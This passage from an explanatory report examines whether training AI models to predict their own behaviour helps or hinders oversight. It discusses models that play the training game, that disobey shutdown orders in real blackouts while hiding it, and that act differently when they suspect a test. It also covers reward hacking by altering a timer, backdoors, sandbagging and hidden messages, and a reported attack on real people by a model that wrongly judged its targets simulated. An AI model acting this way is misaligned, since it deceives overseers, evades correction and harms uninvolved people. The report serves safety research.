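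Cotra (2023) argues in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* that models will probably become more situationally aware because people find such models more useful. For example, a chatbot that knows when its training ended can say that it has no information about later events instead of making something up. Developers could try to hide from a model whether it is in training or in use, but Cotra doubts this would be easy, because a widely used model changes the world and developers would have to remove every sign of those changes from its inputs.

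Cotra mainly worries about a model that "plays the training game". Such a model tries to maximise its reward, or pursues some other goal, and understands that people can correct it. It is helpful while they can, because that is its best strategy, but would change its behaviour once it believed that people could no longer retrain it. Its behaviour therefore depends on how much control it thinks people have, which need not change when the company releases the model.

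A safe model and a model playing the training game can produce the same test results. In one scenario Cotra imagines, developers teach models not to flatter or manipulate users. A model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of examples, one with 100 billion needs a thousand, and one with 10 trillion needs about three. The developers might conclude that large models are naturally inclined to be safe, when large models might just be quicker to work out what their trainers want to see, whether or not they will keep doing it.

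Accurate self-predictions can be interpreted in two ways. If a larger model needs only a few examples to predict accurately that it will refuse dangerous requests in tests, it may have a consistent character that is easy to report. Or it may have inferred how its developers expect it to behave in tests, and both predict that behavior and produce it. Higher accuracy on the same tests would not distinguish between these explanations.

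### Predictions that nobody can check

Developers label a self-prediction by running the model, so they can score predictions only about situations they can run. This is the labelling problem. If T is the set of situations they can run, the training score is

J = average of S(m, y) over the situations in T

Nothing that the model predicts or does outside T affects the score.

Suppose an AI system helps to run a national power grid, and its developers want to know whether it would obey an order to shut down during a blackout. They can't cause a blackout to find out, so they simulate one and use the result as the label. Three models could respond as follows:

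| Model | In the simulation | In a real blackout | Its prediction for a real blackout | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everywhere | obeys | obeys | "I would obey" | right |
| Disobeys in a real blackout and doesn't say so | obeys | disobeys | "I would obey" | right |
| Disobeys in a real blackout and says so | obeys | disobeys | "I would disobey" | wrong |

The model that hides or doesn't know about its disobedience gets full marks while the one that correctly reports it gets none, so training would push the honest model towards the false answer. The developers could avoid this by scoring only questions that are explicitly about the simulation, but then they would have no labels for real blackouts and would have to hope that accuracy about simulations carries over.

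Running more simulations would not help. If the model obeys in all of 3,000 simulations, the developers can be 95% confident that it disobeys in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations. But this calculation assumes that real blackouts are like random draws from the same set of situations as the simulations, which is false if the model can tell when a blackout is real.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with models that predict what people would do in circumstances that never arise. Because nobody can compare such predictions with the truth, a deceptive model can more easily give false ones. They suggest checking whether the predictions fit what people know about how the world changes. Someone asking about a blackout could similarly check whether the model's prediction fits its behaviour in small local outages. But Hubinger and colleagues are wary of relying on such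 checks to contain a deceptive model, and prefer training that makes one less likely to arise.

Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they reason about being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments on a model that sometimes acted covertly. Covert behaviour increased when researchers removed passages about being evaluated from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Editing the reasoning did not account for all of the behaviour, and the speaker could only guess why. One possibility is that the model's internal states still represent a likely evaluation after the visible passages are removed.

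A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people are likely to install. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

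The direct question was about the victims, not what the model would do, but an overseer who heard the reply would probably have expected the model to hold back. A model can therefore answer a question accurately but not act on that information when nobody asks.

Developers can never check a model's answers to some questions about itself. Binder and colleagues hope that introspective models might one day report whether they are suffering or have preferences about how people treat them. They cite a 2023 proposal by Perez and Long to use such reports as evidence about whether models matter morally. Developers can't tell whether a model suffers by running it and observing its behavior, so they would have to train it on questions with checkable answers and hope that its honesty carried over to the others.

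### Asking about situations that nobody can stage

Self-predictions would be most useful in situations that developers can't test directly. If developers want to know what a model would do in a blackout, for example, asking it may be one of their few options.

Binder and colleagues suggest that overseers could ask a model how it interprets an ambiguous task, which might reveal a dangerous assumption before anyone relies on it. For example, the answer might show that a model told to tidy a database would treat old customer records as clutter. They also argue that a model may be well placed to interpret its own internal states because it already uses them to produce its behaviour, whereas a person or another model would have to learn what those states mean.

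A model's self-predictions can be useful even if they often miss a problem. Suppose one model in ten would disobey in a blackout, 30% of those correctly predict it, and 1% of the models that would obey wrongly predict that they would disobey. If a model predicts that it would disobey, the chance that it would rises from 10% to 77%, but if it predicts that it would obey, the chance falls only to about 7%. Overseers could therefore investigate when a model predicts that it would disobey, but they shouldn't treat a prediction that it would obey as proof of safety.

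*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training, even without training in self-description. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, where the correct answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never mentioned risk, but when later asked to describe its behaviour, the model described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

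They also gave models backdoors, meaning unusual behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is a small version of the labelling problem, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only normal behaviour. The models could sometimes report whether they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent. By default, however, they could not state the trigger, so a developer could learn that a model had a backdoor without learning what would activate it.

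These results are encouraging, but the researchers had recently trained one strong habit into each model. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about tendencies acquired in normal training, and mostly got descriptions that would fit any AI assistant. A model may be able to report a recent, obvious change but not the many weaker tendencies that an overseer also needs to know about.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

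In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession when asked. In the confession, the model reports how well it complied with its instructions, in letter and in spirit. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose a user asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model changes the timer instead. It may get a reward if the scoring procedure doesn't detect this. If it then admits to changing the timer, it keeps that reward and gets another for the honest confession. The model therefore loses no reward by confessing, but the training doesn't discourage it from cheating.

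The researchers tested the model on tasks likely to make it invent facts, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit flaws in its reward. On average, it broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of its misconduct that it confessed to depends on how often it broke the rules. If it did so in 20% of cases, it confessed to 78% of its misconduct, but if it did so in 10%, it confessed to only 56%. The researchers found that the model often confessed honestly and that training improved this modestly.

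The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. This is plausible for obvious misconduct, because a model would have to invent a convincing story to hide it. It is less certain for misconduct that the scoring procedure can't recognise, since a false denial might earn as much as a true one. A confession is also easier to write than a forecast about a future blackout, because the model can reread what it has just done.

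### Does the training make models more aware of their situation?

Both the hoped-for benefits and the feared harms depend on models predicting things about themselves that they weren't trained to predict. The most direct evidence comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers and then ran further tests on it.

They used the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine et al., 2024), which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some require the model to state facts about itself, and others require it to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. In one task, Predict Tokens, the model has to predict its own output, much as it does in self-prediction training.

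Any extra training might improve a model's score by giving it practice with such questions. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks, but put worked examples in each prompt so that the copy could learn what to do without introspection. They tested each version with and without a situating prompt, which tells the model that it is a language model and should answer as one.

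| Version of GPT-4o | All SAD tasks | All SAD tasks, with reminder | Predict Tokens | Predict Tokens, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Trained on similar tasks | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Trained to predict itself | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Self-prediction training greatly improved the score on Predict Tokens but did not raise the overall score above that of the comparison model. Since the overall score includes Predict Tokens, the trained model may not have improved on the other tasks. The reminder, a few sentences in the prompt, raised the original model's overall score more than self-prediction training did.

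Binder and colleagues also tested three abilities that could help a model work against its overseers. In the coordination test, copies of a model try to choose the same option without communicating, and the score measures how much more often they agree when told to coordinate. The original GPT-4o scored −0.05 and the self-trained version scored 0, so telling the copies to coordinate didn't help either model. The self-trained model was worse than the comparison model at sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, and one percentage point better at hiding messages in ordinary text. The researchers considered the one-point gain too small to matter, because two training runs of the same kind could differ by as much.

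These results are evidence against the idea that self-prediction training always makes a model more aware of its situation. But they come from a 2024 model that learned to answer short questions about letters, words and choices, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained a much more capable model to predict its behaviour in safety tests. Binder and colleagues say that introspection could help copies of a model coordinate in future.

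Other studies also find that training in self-prediction improves little beyond the trained tasks. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Self-Prediction*, a student project by York, Sauers and colleagues, rewarded a model for several kinds of self-prediction, including turning a word into numbers that a copy of itself could decode. The model got better at sending these coded words and improved slightly on words it had not trained on, but it did not improve on tests of calibration or alignment.

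*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their own internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron was. The researchers altered the signals during training so that the reports would depend on the signals themselves. The skill carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers absent from training. According to the paper, introspection could help with transparency, but it could also be a first step towards deception and recognising tests.

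Such narrow learning limits the benefits as well as the risks. If training a model on letters doesn't teach it to recognise tests, training it on simulated blackouts may not teach it to report what it would do in a real one. A method that generalised well enough to answer an overseer's hardest questions would also be more likely to teach the model things nobody intended.

### How often current models suspect a test

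Recent models often consider that they may be in a test. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

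Anthropic used a narrower measure, based on transcripts of automated safety audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

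The two figures differ partly because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Both figures come only from tests, so neither shows how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 also wondered about being tested in 96% of its conversations with real users, its suspicion would not help it distinguish the two.

For an overseer, it matters more whether suspecting a test makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of this. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its test results would be a better guide to how it behaves in real use, even if it recognised every test. A self-prediction objective would also give it no reward for telling tests from real use.

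Neither the institute's results nor Anthropic's isolate the effect of self-prediction training. Both describe finished models that went through many kinds of training, and newer models are also more capable in other ways. An experiment could isolate the effect by training two identical copies of a model, one on records of its own behaviour and the other on the same questions with a different model's answers. Researchers would then compare how well the copies distinguish tests from real conversations, and how much each changes its behaviour when it believes nobody is testing it.
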